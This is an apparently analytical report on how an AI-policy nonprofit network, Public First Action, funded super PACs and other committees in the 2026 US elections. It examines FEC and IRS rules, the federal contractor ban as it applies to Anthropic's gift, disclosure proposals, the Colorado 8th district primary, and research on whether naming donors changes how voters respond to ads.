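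The super PACs received $2.795 million in total, 56 per cent of the original gift, but neither nonprofit that paid them gave them more than half of its own money. The second nonprofit gave 47.6 per cent of what it had received, and RightOn Issues gave 33.6 per cent of what it spent that year. In *Amended Complaint*, two Georgia voters, Shklovsky and Lewicki (2023), argued that somebody had deliberately split the money this way, because a group that spends most of its money on elections has to register and name its donors.

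The nonprofits denied the allegation. Their officers swore that they knew of no directive about how to use the money, and the coalition had assured its donor in writing that it would decide "in its sole discretion". The FEC's lawyers still recommended an investigation. At that stage they needed only "reason to believe" that a violation might have occurred, a standard one court has called a "very low evidentiary bar".

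An FEC investigation needs the votes of four commissioners. The commissioners split 3–3 on 24 June 2024 and voted to close the file on 3 July (FEC, 2024). The three who voted against published their reasons nearly a month later, according to Lewicki and Shklovsky (2024), who sued to overturn the dismissal. CREW, the watchdog representing them, says the three Republican commissioners required too much evidence to open an investigation and read the ban too narrowly. The FEC has defended the dismissal in court.

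On 30 September 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the claim about the standard of evidence, but had not yet decided whether the FEC's dismissal was lawful. The voters' victory may have little practical effect, because the agency has probably lost its chance to fine anyone. Its lawyers had calculated that the time limit on the case would run out between July 2025 and January 2026. More than six years after the gift, the public still doesn't know who made it.

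Public First Action looks much less like a front than the Georgia nonprofits did:

| Sign of a front | Georgia nonprofits | Public First Action |
|---|---|---|
| New when it first gave to a super PAC | Yes, 10 to 11 weeks old | Fairly new: founded in 2025, first recorded gift that December |
| Passed money on quickly | Yes, within three days in one case | Unknown |
| Little other activity | Almost none at two of the three | Advertising, education and lobbying |
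| One donor behind the money | Yes, for nearly all of the coalition's | Unknown, but Anthropic was not the only donor |
| Emptied out afterwards | Yes, no income after 2020 and later dissolved | No, it said it had over $50 million in cash in April 2026 |

The two unknowns still matter. Suppose a donor gave Public First Action $1.5 million on 22 February 2026 and asked it to send the money to Jobs and Democracy PAC. Both groups' reports would look the same as if the nonprofit had made the decision alone. The public record contains no evidence that this happened, but it doesn't rule it out.

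The ban on giving in another person's name doesn't obviously cover the $2 million that went to Latino Victory Fund for advertising in Colorado, because Public First Action apparently gave the money in its own name to a committee that had to report the gift. Transformer reported that the fund spent half of it supporting Manny Rutinel and half opposing Shannon Bird, and did not have to report the payment until the month after the primary. That delay hid Public First Action's role from voters.

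Brad Carson was on both the sending and receiving ends of some of the transfers, which may even help the network here. If he and his colleagues chose where the money went, then Public First Action was the real contributor and no donor was using its name to conceal a contribution. But the FEC lawyers treated a group as either the true source of a contribution or a conduit for someone else, never both. This defence would therefore make the whole $24.3 million that Public First Action sent to its super PACs by the end of September count as its own election spending.

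### When a nonprofit must register as a political committee

A group becomes a political committee under the statute if it raises or spends more than $1,000 in a year to influence federal elections. In *Buckley v. Valeo*, the Supreme Court limited this definition to groups that candidates control or whose "major purpose" is electing or defeating candidates, because it would otherwise cover almost any organisation that took an interest in politics.

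Neither the court nor the FEC has set a percentage for that test. The FEC looks at each group's statements and spending. Shklovsky and Lewicki thought a group would "unequivocally" have to register if more than half of its spending went to federal elections. A complaint against Public First Action would have to show roughly that much federal election spending, or other strong evidence that electing candidates was its main purpose.

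Public First Action's stated mission of educating Americans about AI and advancing a policy agenda suggests that the transfers don't raise a legal problem. Its spending is harder to judge because it has not said how much it has spent. It gave $2 million to Latino Victory Fund in addition to the $24.3 million, so those gifts make up less than half of its spending only if it spent more than $26.3 million on other things.

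Its advertisements about politicians might also count. In 2016 a federal judge ruled in *CREW v. FEC* that commissioners could not automatically exclude advertisements that mention candidates but don't ask for a vote. But the FEC would have to judge each advertisement individually. Senator Josh Hawley, for example, appeared in the group's advertising but was not up for election in 2026, and Byron Donalds was running for governor of Florida, which isn't a federal office.

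Registration would require the group to list every donor who gave more than $200, including people who wanted to fund only education. That is far more disclosure than Transformer asked for. The group therefore has a strong reason to keep its other spending high, apart from anything the tax code requires.

### The tax limit in numbers

To enforce the tax limit, the IRS would have to look at everything the group did and show that election work was its primary activity. The IRS would count work on state and local races, which the FEC's test leaves out.

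Most of the group's known election spending consists of gifts to super PACs. The table compares these gifts with three guesses at its total spending for 2026. The highest guess, $100 million, is roughly the sum of the $80 million the group told Axios it had raised by June and Anthropic's second gift, assuming the group spent it all. The amounts include transfers within the network up to 30 September and assume that none followed.

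| What counts as election work | Amount | Share of $50m | Share of $75m | Share of $100m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts to the network's three super PACs | $24.3m | 49% | 32% | 24% |
| Plus the gift to Latino Victory Fund | $26.3m | 53% | 35% | 26% |
| Plus $3m for Scott Wiener, if the nonprofit paid it | $29.3m | 59% | 39% | 29% |
| Plus the whole $15m advertising campaign for Republicans | $44.3m | 89% | 59% | 44% |

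If the group spent $75 million or more, its gifts to super PACs would fall below even the 40 per cent limit that cautious lawyers recommend, but if it spent $50 million, the gifts would be at or above the usual limit. The bottom row probably overstates the group's political spending, because some of that campaign was probably ordinary issue advertising. Under the "no substantial part" test that the IRS proposed in the Freedom Path case, every figure in the table would presumably be too high.

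The usual test compares a group's election work with what it spends, so unspent money doesn't help the group. If much of the cash that Carson described to Axios in April was still unspent at the end of December, the total that counts for the test could be well below $100 million.

Anthropic's gifts make the limit easier to meet. If the nonprofit spent the full $40 million on education and policy in 2026, and its only other work was on elections, it could spend up to $38.4 million on elections under a 49 per cent limit or $26.7 million under a 40 per cent limit. The known gifts to super PACs, excluding the one for Wiener, fall just under the lower figure. So a group with this much restricted money could plausibly have sent $26 million to super PACs and stayed within the rules.

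The group's tax return for 2026 should settle most of this. It will show the group's total spending, the amount it reports as political spending, and the political organisations it paid. It won't include the donors' names or show whether the group classified its advertisements correctly, which the IRS could decide only by examining the advertisements.

### Government contractors and Anthropic's gift

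Federal law bars a company that holds or is negotiating a federal contract from contributing to a party, political committee or candidate, or to anyone else for a political purpose. The ban covers direct and indirect contributions, but the FEC applies it only to federal elections. It is meant to stop companies from buying contracts with campaign money and officials from demanding contributions from those companies.

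Anthropic had a clear reason to worry about this, because the Defense Department had awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole banning federal contractors* explained the problem before Anthropic had given Public First Action anything. The article has no date, but it cites a New York Times report of 25 November 2025 and describes Carson's network as still being set up, so it probably appeared within a few weeks of that report.

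The Examiner described a simple loophole in which Anthropic could give anonymously to the nonprofit, which could then pay a super PAC. Craig Holman, who lobbies on campaign finance for the watchdog Public Citizen, told the paper that earmarking the money for the super PAC would still be illegal. He also said that the FEC tended to "look the other way" when contractors gave indirectly, and that none of his many complaints about this had led to enforcement. Neither Carson nor a spokesperson would promise to refuse Anthropic's money, and Anthropic did not respond.

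Anthropic gave openly in February, but the gift still raised a legal question. Proving a violation would require showing that Anthropic was a contractor at the time and that it gave the money for use in federal elections. People widely assumed that the gift would pay for election advertising, which seemed to establish the second point.

A question from Transformer about this ban prompted Anthropic to reveal its restriction. If the restriction was in place from the beginning and Public First Action followed it, the gift was probably legal. The April statement mentioned only federal elections, the only elections to which the FEC applies the ban. This suggests that lawyers had the rule in mind, although Anthropic didn't say so. The wording it published in July was broader than the ban required.

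The gift meant that more of the other donors' money could go to elections, but that probably doesn't change the legal answer, because the contractor ban depends on the purpose of the contractor's own gift. Someone filing a complaint could argue that the purpose was to free up election money, but they would need evidence such as an internal email to get far. Gifts from Anthropic's staff, including Dario Amodei's $1 million, are less of a legal problem because people who work for a contractor may give their own money.

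Less is known about the unnamed donors than about Anthropic. If another contractor or a foreign donor had supplied part of the $24.3 million for use in elections, voters and watchdogs would have almost no way to find out. Federal law bans both from paying for American elections. There is no evidence that either did so, but a donor list would let people check. They can already check Perplex AI's gift to Leading the Future, and object to it, because the super PAC had to report it.

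Even when a contractor gives openly, the penalty can be small. The Examiner notes that after the Hamilton Company gave $300,000 to a super PAC in the 2020 elections, the FEC fined it $56,000, less than a fifth of the gift.

### A regulator that could not act

The FEC could not have fined anyone in 2026, because it had lacked a quorum since the end of April 2025. NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026) reports that the two remaining commissioners could not, among other things, investigate suspected violations, issue fines, write rules or give formal legal advice. The lack of advice also affected groups that wanted to obey the law, since Public First Action could not have obtained an official opinion on its plans even if it had asked.

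The agency's staff kept publishing reports and flagging missing information, which is why outsiders could trace the transfers. Shana Broussard, one of the two commissioners, asked for new colleagues in her *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* (2026), saying that six commissioners would be best "but we'll take four".

Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, thought the Senate would probably confirm the Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, on 7 December. They would join two Democrats on the FEC, which has a backlog of more than 300 enforcement cases. About a third of those cases are close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. Any new complaint about the 2026 elections would compete with them for the time of a shrinking staff.

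Even with a quorum of four commissioners, all four would have to agree to open an investigation, so either party could block it. In MUR 8110, the commission had six members and still didn't reach four votes to proceed, although the agency's own lawyers had recommended it. A complaint against Public First Action would start with weaker evidence than that case did.

The Justice Department can prosecute deliberate violations without waiting for the FEC, and the IRS can examine a nonprofit's taxes. There is no public sign that either has looked at the network. In practice, Public First Action's compliance in 2026 depended on its own lawyers and its donors' good judgment.

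### What stricter disclosure laws would have required

Legislators have tried to make nonprofits name the donors behind their election spending, most prominently through the DISCLOSE Act. Congress has considered versions of the bill since 2010 but has not enacted any. A Senate vote to advance it failed 49–49 in September 2022.

Recent versions of the DISCLOSE Act would require a nonprofit that spends $10,000 or more on campaigns, including gifts to super PACs, to report within 24 hours and name its donors of $10,000 or more. A nonprofit that pays for campaigns from a separate account would have to name only the donors to that account. It could also leave out donors who had forbidden it in writing to use their gifts for campaigns.

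If these rules had applied to the transfers that began on 17 February 2026, voters would have had a list of large donors before the Texas and North Carolina primaries on 3 March. The list would probably not have included Anthropic, but it would have shown who funded most of the first $5.5 million, which is close to what Transformer wanted.

Arizona has gone further in its own elections. In 2022, 72 per cent of its voters approved the Voters' Right to Know Act, which requires large campaign spenders to trace contributions above $5,000 back to their original source. An organisation that passes money to such a spender must, if asked, identify anyone who supplied more than $2,500 of it. Before using a donor's money for campaign advertising, a group must tell the donor and allow 21 days to opt out.

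The Arizona law covers only state and local campaigns, so it did not apply to the network's congressional advertising. Under a federal version, Jobs and Democracy PAC would have had to ask Public First Action whose money it was and name the larger donors in its reports, rather than listing only the nonprofit. Public First Action would have needed to warn those donors by late January to make its first February transfers on time.

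Opponents say such laws expose people who meant to support a cause and had no interest in a particular race. The opt-out addresses much of this objection, since donors who don't use it were at least warned. It doesn't help donors who want to fund election work and have a real reason to fear retaliation. Both the federal bill and Arizona's law make some allowance for donors in danger, but someone who fears only for their career would probably not qualify.

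Tracing is also inexact when gifts are pooled. A nonprofit with $100 million could presumably assign its $24.3 million of transfers to donors who don't mind publicity, and its education spending to donors who prefer privacy. The published names would be accurate under the rules, but voters might be misled about who made the election spending possible.

Small groups have a more practical complaint, which is that notices, waiting periods and records of other people's donors cost money. Public First Action could easily afford the lawyers, but a local nonprofit that wanted to spend $60,000 on a campaign might decide to stay out. Two conservative nonprofits, the Center for Arizona Policy and the Arizona Free Enterprise Club, challenged Arizona's law as a violation of free speech and privacy. A state appeals court upheld the law in 2024, and the nonprofits took the case to the state's supreme court.

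Rules that require super PACs to name the original sources of their money also need quick deadlines to be useful to voters. The Brennan Center describes a new super PAC that spent $6.5 million supporting Representative Thomas Massie in the last weeks of his Kentucky primary and did not have to report its funders until after the vote. If such a rule had applied but the filing dates had stayed the same, Kentucky's voters would still have learned the original sources only after the primary.

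## What voters lose when the donors are unnamed

Transformer's April complaint was about voters, so its strength depends on what a voter could have found out before voting. Voters may lack three kinds of information. They may never learn the original source of the money. They may learn which organisation funded an advertiser only after the vote. And the advertisement may not mention the cause its funder cares about, so voters can't tell from it why it was made.

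These problems need different remedies. Earlier filing dates would reveal the funder before the vote, but if the funder is a nonprofit, they wouldn't reveal its donors. Publishing a donor list wouldn't change the subject of the advertisements. Colorado voters faced all three problems at once in June 2026.

### Two million dollars in Colorado

Manny Rutinel and Shannon Bird, both state lawmakers, wanted the Democratic nomination for Colorado's 8th congressional district. Rutinel had sponsored a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies and the Colorado AI Act, which the state later replaced with weaker rules. Bird had opposed the AI Act because she thought it would stifle innovation, according to Axios' *AI leaders pour millions into 8th District primary* (2026). Public First Action had an obvious reason to prefer Rutinel.

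The group gave $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, though it could have supported him through Jobs and Democracy PAC. The fund is a committee that works to elect Latinos and belongs to an organisation the actress Eva Longoria co-founded in 2014. The gift was very large for the fund, which had raised only $363,456 since January and held $912,725 at the end of April, according to its April 2026 report.

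On 10 June the fund reported its first $1 million of advertising, which had started the day before. Latino Victory Fund's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) lists $500,000 for Rutinel and $500,000 against Bird. Each half consisted of $250,000 for television, $240,000 for online advertisements and $10,000 for text messages. A second round began on 16 June and brought the totals to $1 million for Rutinel and $1 million against Bird.

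| Date in 2026 | Event | What the public could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | The fund files its April report | It has less than $1 million |
| 10 June | It reports its first advertisements | The candidates, the amounts and the consultant it paid |
| 16 June | More advertisements begin | Another $1 million of spending |
| 24 June | Local news coverage of tech money in the race | The fund has spent $2 million, source unknown |
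| 30 June | Rutinel wins the primary | Nothing more about the source |
| 1 July | A news report names Public First Action | The funder |
| 20 July | The fund's report for June is due | The funder, in an official record |

A careful reader could have worked out that somebody new was paying, because the fund spent more than twice what it had held at the end of April. But the fund files monthly, so it did not have to disclose a June gift until 20 July. A committee that filed quarterly would probably have had to file a report before the primary, covering money up to 10 June, which might have revealed at least part of the gift. The fund was already filing monthly in the spring, so there is no sign that it chose the schedule to hide anything.

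Reporters came fairly close to uncovering Public First Action's role. Six days before the vote, Axios counted $5.5 million of television advertising from groups with ties to the tech industry, including the fund's $2 million. It traced some of the other money to the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen and to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and called other parts untraceable, but it did not mention Public First Action. Bird replied that "our district isn't for sale", but she could complain only about tech money in general and couldn't tell voters that a group campaigning for AI safeguards had funded a $1 million attack on her.

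Bird also had outside help from the super PAC Women Vote, which spent about $1.3 million attacking Rutinel, according to KUNC's *Manny Rutinel defeats Shannon Bird in Democratic primary* (2026). A voter who looked up Women Vote would quickly have found Emily's List, a well-known group that supports women candidates, and understood what it wanted.

### The group's reply and the pop-up comparison

Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, Public First Action's spokesperson, confirmed the transfer when Transformer asked. He said the group "did not pay for any particular expenditures" and that Latino Victory Fund had decided which advertisements to run. He expected the fund to report the money on time.

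The reply may well be true. The fund had endorsed Rutinel in October 2025, long before its advertisements, and it presumably understands a district that is 40 per cent Latino better than an AI policy group does. But the reply is about who controlled the advertisements, and voters didn't know who had made them possible. The fund could not have afforded $2 million of advertising from its April balance, and the amount it received matches what it spent on this one race. Public First Action could have announced the gift at any time before the primary, without waiting for the fund's report. On the day of the primary, it announced that it had raised $80 million.

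Public First Action may have had reasons to keep its involvement quiet. The New York Times had reported the week before that House Majority PAC, the Democrats' main super PAC for House races, was discouraging AI groups from spending in this race. Nobody has shown that this is why Public First Action used the fund.

Transformer described the method, without naming the groups, to Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the Campaign Legal Center who used to work in the FEC's enforcement division. She thought it followed the logic of "pop-up" PACs, which form so late in a campaign that their first donor reports aren't due until after the vote. Voters see a pop-up PAC's name and spending but can't learn who is behind it before they vote.

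Three such committees appeared before the Illinois primaries in March 2026, according to The Intercept. Reports filed after the vote showed that the super PAC of the pro-Israel lobbying group AIPAC had funded two of them, Elect Chicago Women and Affordable Chicago Now. Elect Chicago Women had in turn given $1 million to the third, Chicago Progressive Partnership, which promoted one pro-Palestinian candidate in an apparent attempt to take votes from another.

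The case resembles the Colorado one in its timing but in little else. Latino Victory Fund is a real organisation with a record and a cause, and it had already picked its candidate. But that makes the concealment more effective in one respect. Voters may be wary of a group whose name means nothing to them, but a Latino voter in the district could reasonably have thought these advertisements reflected the judgement of a Latino group spending its own supporters' money.

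The Public First network had used another group's PAC more openly earlier in the year. It supported Scott Wiener's campaign for a House seat in California through a PAC funded by Garry Tan and other tech figures, and Transformer acknowledged that the public learned of this well before election day. The disclosure doesn't seem to have deterred the network, which was reportedly giving more to support Wiener in October. Wiener's voters knew that an AI safety network was supporting him, although the donors behind any money from the nonprofit were still unnamed. Public First Action could have given Colorado's voters the same information without naming its donors.

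### Advertisements that don't mention AI

Knowing the funder mattered more because the advertisements focused on issues other than AI. Transformer found that the fund's online advertisements concentrated on immigration, prescription drug costs and voting rights. One advertisement attacked Bird for voting against a state bill to stop local authorities from cooperating with ICE, the federal immigration agency, and presented Rutinel as "the proud son of a Latina immigrant".

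Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for and against candidates in the midterms, and used FEC filings to trace their funding. Across both AI networks, the advertisements "often do not mention AI at all". Many of the examples come from Google's public archive of political advertising, so the study better reflects what people saw online than what they saw on television or received in the post.

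Koltai also found that each network gave Democrats and Republicans opposite messages. Leading the Future funded an advertisement praising Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA", and another calling Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". In Texas, Public First Action's super PACs ran advertisements for Carlos De La Cruz, a Republican, and Colin Allred, a Democrat, that took opposite sides on Donald Trump. None of these four advertisements mentions AI.

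This is less sinister than it may sound, because campaigns talk about whatever they think will win votes, and few people choose a member of Congress mainly for their views on AI. The claims in the advertisements can be accurate and relevant whoever paid for them. A voter who cares most about immigration might have been right to choose Rutinel on that basis.

Leading the Future has a stronger motive than Public First Action to avoid the subject. Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen told Sledge that AI companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout", and polls show distrust of AI in both parties. Public First Action wants safeguards that most voters support, so it has less reason to hide its aims. It might still have worried that voters would dislike money from people who work in AI.

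When a message doesn't reveal the cause behind it, voters have to rely on the sponsor's name, but they can't learn from "Jobs and Democracy PAC" or "Defending Our Values PAC" that the cause is AI. Ports, discussing party-specific committees in general, told The Intercept that they are probably less deceptive than pop-ups but still misleading. Republicans are less likely to trust a message from a super PAC that also supports Democrats, and the separate names keep them from noticing that support.

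### Would donors' names change any votes?

Political scientists have tested this mostly by showing people the same attack advertisement with different information about who paid for it.

Washington Monthly's *Are attack ads by independent groups more effective* (2012) describes an experiment by Deborah Jordan Brooks and Michael Murov in which people saw positive advertisements for two candidates and then an attack on one of them. The attack named either no sponsor, the opposing candidate, or an invented group called "Citizens for a Better State Government". It worked better when it came from the group. People didn't find the group more persuasive, but they turned against the opposing candidate only when that candidate sponsored the attack. The advertisements against Bird probably benefited in this way, but any outside group gets the same benefit, including one that names all its donors.

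For *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), Dowling and Wichowsky showed 1,213 people a real attack advertisement from the 2010 Senate race in Missouri and varied how much participants learned about the interests behind it, according to Raw Story's *Disclosing donors hurts political attack ads but keeping them secret hurts worse* (2013). People who saw information about the donors were more supportive of the candidate under attack. This is the best evidence here that naming donors can weaken an advertisement.

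A later experiment had less clear results. Dowling, Fowler and colleagues (2016), in *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising*, recruited 2,020 people online and showed them an attack ad against Mike Erickson, a fictional state senator. Some saw the usual disclaimer, which names only the group. Some saw the names of four top donors, who had each given $1.1 million to $3 million. Others read that the group "does not disclose the identity of its donors", saw the opposing candidate named as the sponsor, or saw no disclaimer.

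Every version of the attack lowered Erickson's rating by more than one point on a five-point scale. He did slightly better among people who saw the donors' names than among those who saw no disclaimer, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Only 16 per cent of all participants said they would vote for him, though significantly more did so after seeing the names than after reading that the group kept its donors secret.

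The most useful comparison for Public First Action is between the donors' names and the usual disclaimer, since that is roughly the change its critics want. Dowling and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in voting between the two. Telling people that the donors were secret didn't weaken the attack either, although the 2013 study had suggested that this could damage a group's credibility. The researchers thought their wording might have been too subtle.

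The 2016 experiment has other limits. Its participants were online volunteers paid 40 cents, and the attack included a complaint about "special interests", which may have made all of them think about outside money. A full study of real campaigns would be much harder, because voters see many advertisements over several weeks and hear about the candidates from other people.

Lesenyie's experiment in *Reading the Fine Print?* is closer to what happened in Colorado. People generally judged unknown interest groups credible and followed their advice, but many rejected the same argument when it came from a sponsor they didn't trust. Pleasant names such as "Citizens for Safety" could deceive them. Naming the main donors helped most when people knew little else. If an unknown group can gain trust through its name, a respected Latino organisation can presumably do so more easily, though nobody seems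 to have tested a familiar group with a hidden funder.

These results don't fully apply to the Public First network. The experiments used attacks, whereas the network mostly praised candidates. Participants also saw the donors' names on the screen. Most voters would learn a name in an FEC filing only if a reporter or a rival campaign passed it on, and many of the names would mean nothing to them. In a general election, a candidate's party usually matters far more to voters than the donors. Information about money could have more influence in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party and where the network did most of its spending.

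Withholding the donors' names probably did not affect the result in Colorado. Rutinel had been the favourite on a prediction market since December, and he won the primary by roughly 30 points, according to Semafor's *Democratic group offers Colorado primary postmortem* (2026). About 15 in every 100 voters would have had to switch to Bird to produce a tie, and nothing in these experiments suggests that naming a funder could shift that many. Rutinel won the seat in November, according to BOLD PAC's *Democrats' next push to be more likable with Latinos*, which lists him among the members-elect.

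North Carolina's 4th district was much closer. Valerie Foushee, whom Jobs and Democracy PAC supported with $1.6 million, beat Nida Allam by 49.2 per cent to 48.2 per cent in the March primary. If one voter in 200 had switched from Foushee to Allam, they would have tied. Allam told The Intercept that outside spending had helped decide the race. She may be right, but that doesn't mean naming the donors would have changed the result.

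### Whether voters already knew enough

Public First Action's best answer is that voters could already find out what it wanted. It campaigns openly for AI safeguards, and anyone who looked up its super PACs could learn they belonged to the same network. Rivera-Rodriguez told The Intercept in May that the group did not intend to name its donors, but that its ads carried the required disclaimers. He said he would welcome a broader conversation about transparency, "starting with" the money big tech companies spend to prevent regulation.

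Even in Colorado, voters who read the press coverage could have guessed the motive for the outside spending without knowing who funded it. Axios connected the spending with Rutinel's support for AI regulation, and employees of AI companies had given his campaign more than $250,000 in their own names.

Knowing a group's aims is a fairly good substitute for knowing its donors when the network's own super PACs run the advertisements. Someone deciding how far to trust Jobs and Democracy PAC probably learns more from knowing that the group wants AI regulation than from a list of donors they don't recognize. This doesn't work for Latino Victory Fund, because voters can't look up the aims of a group they don't know is involved.

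Voters can know a group's aim without knowing its funders' interests. An academic who fears a catastrophe might fund a campaign for AI safeguards, and so might an investor who expects the rules to hurt a competitor. Both would support the same candidate, but a voter might weigh their advice differently. Voters can debate the motives of the Anthropic employees who gave openly, but not those of the unnamed donors who supplied most of the money.

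Because the donors were unnamed, voters in North Carolina could also attribute the money to the wrong one. At the time of the 3 March primary, the press still treated Anthropic as the source of the election money. The nonprofit's gifts to Jobs and Democracy PAC and Anthropic's restriction became public only weeks later. In May, Allam still blamed Anthropic and its backers, accusing them of "trying to confuse folks" by dividing their spending between the parties. If the restriction held, the voters who had followed the news most closely were probably the most likely to be wrong about who paid.

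Voters argued about the wrong company and didn't discuss the people who did pay for the advertisements. That is a loss even if it changed no votes. A donor list would have prevented this but would have reduced the donors' privacy somewhat. A plain statement in February that Anthropic's money wasn't paying for the advertisements would also have prevented it, without reducing the other donors' privacy.

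### The last weeks before November

Hidden funders were common by the end of the 2026 campaign. *Pop-Up Super PACs with Undisclosed Donors Spent Millions Days Before Midterms* (Cook, 2026) describes Our Heritage Matters, a super PAC that registered on 15 October, the day after the period covered by the last pre-election report ended. By 2 November it had spent more than $8 million on 61 races in 18 states. On its website, the group promised to defend American culture and traditions, but it spent over $3.5 million opposing Republicans and $4.4 million supporting third-party candidates. It did not have to name its donors until 3 December.

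Political Wire's *Dark Money and Sly Tricks Were Everywhere* (2026) quotes the New York Times as saying that the reports due that day revealed many late manoeuvres, "albeit not all of the donors funding them". *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026), also from Political Wire, quotes the Times as reporting that at least $26 million reached a cluster of Democratic super PACs through a nonprofit formed only weeks earlier. A watchdog has filed a federal complaint about it.

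That is slightly more than the $24.3 million Public First Action had sent to its own super PACs by the end of September. The donors are equally hidden in both cases. But Public First Action had been campaigning publicly for months, so a voter who saw its name could at least find out who ran it and what it wanted from Congress.
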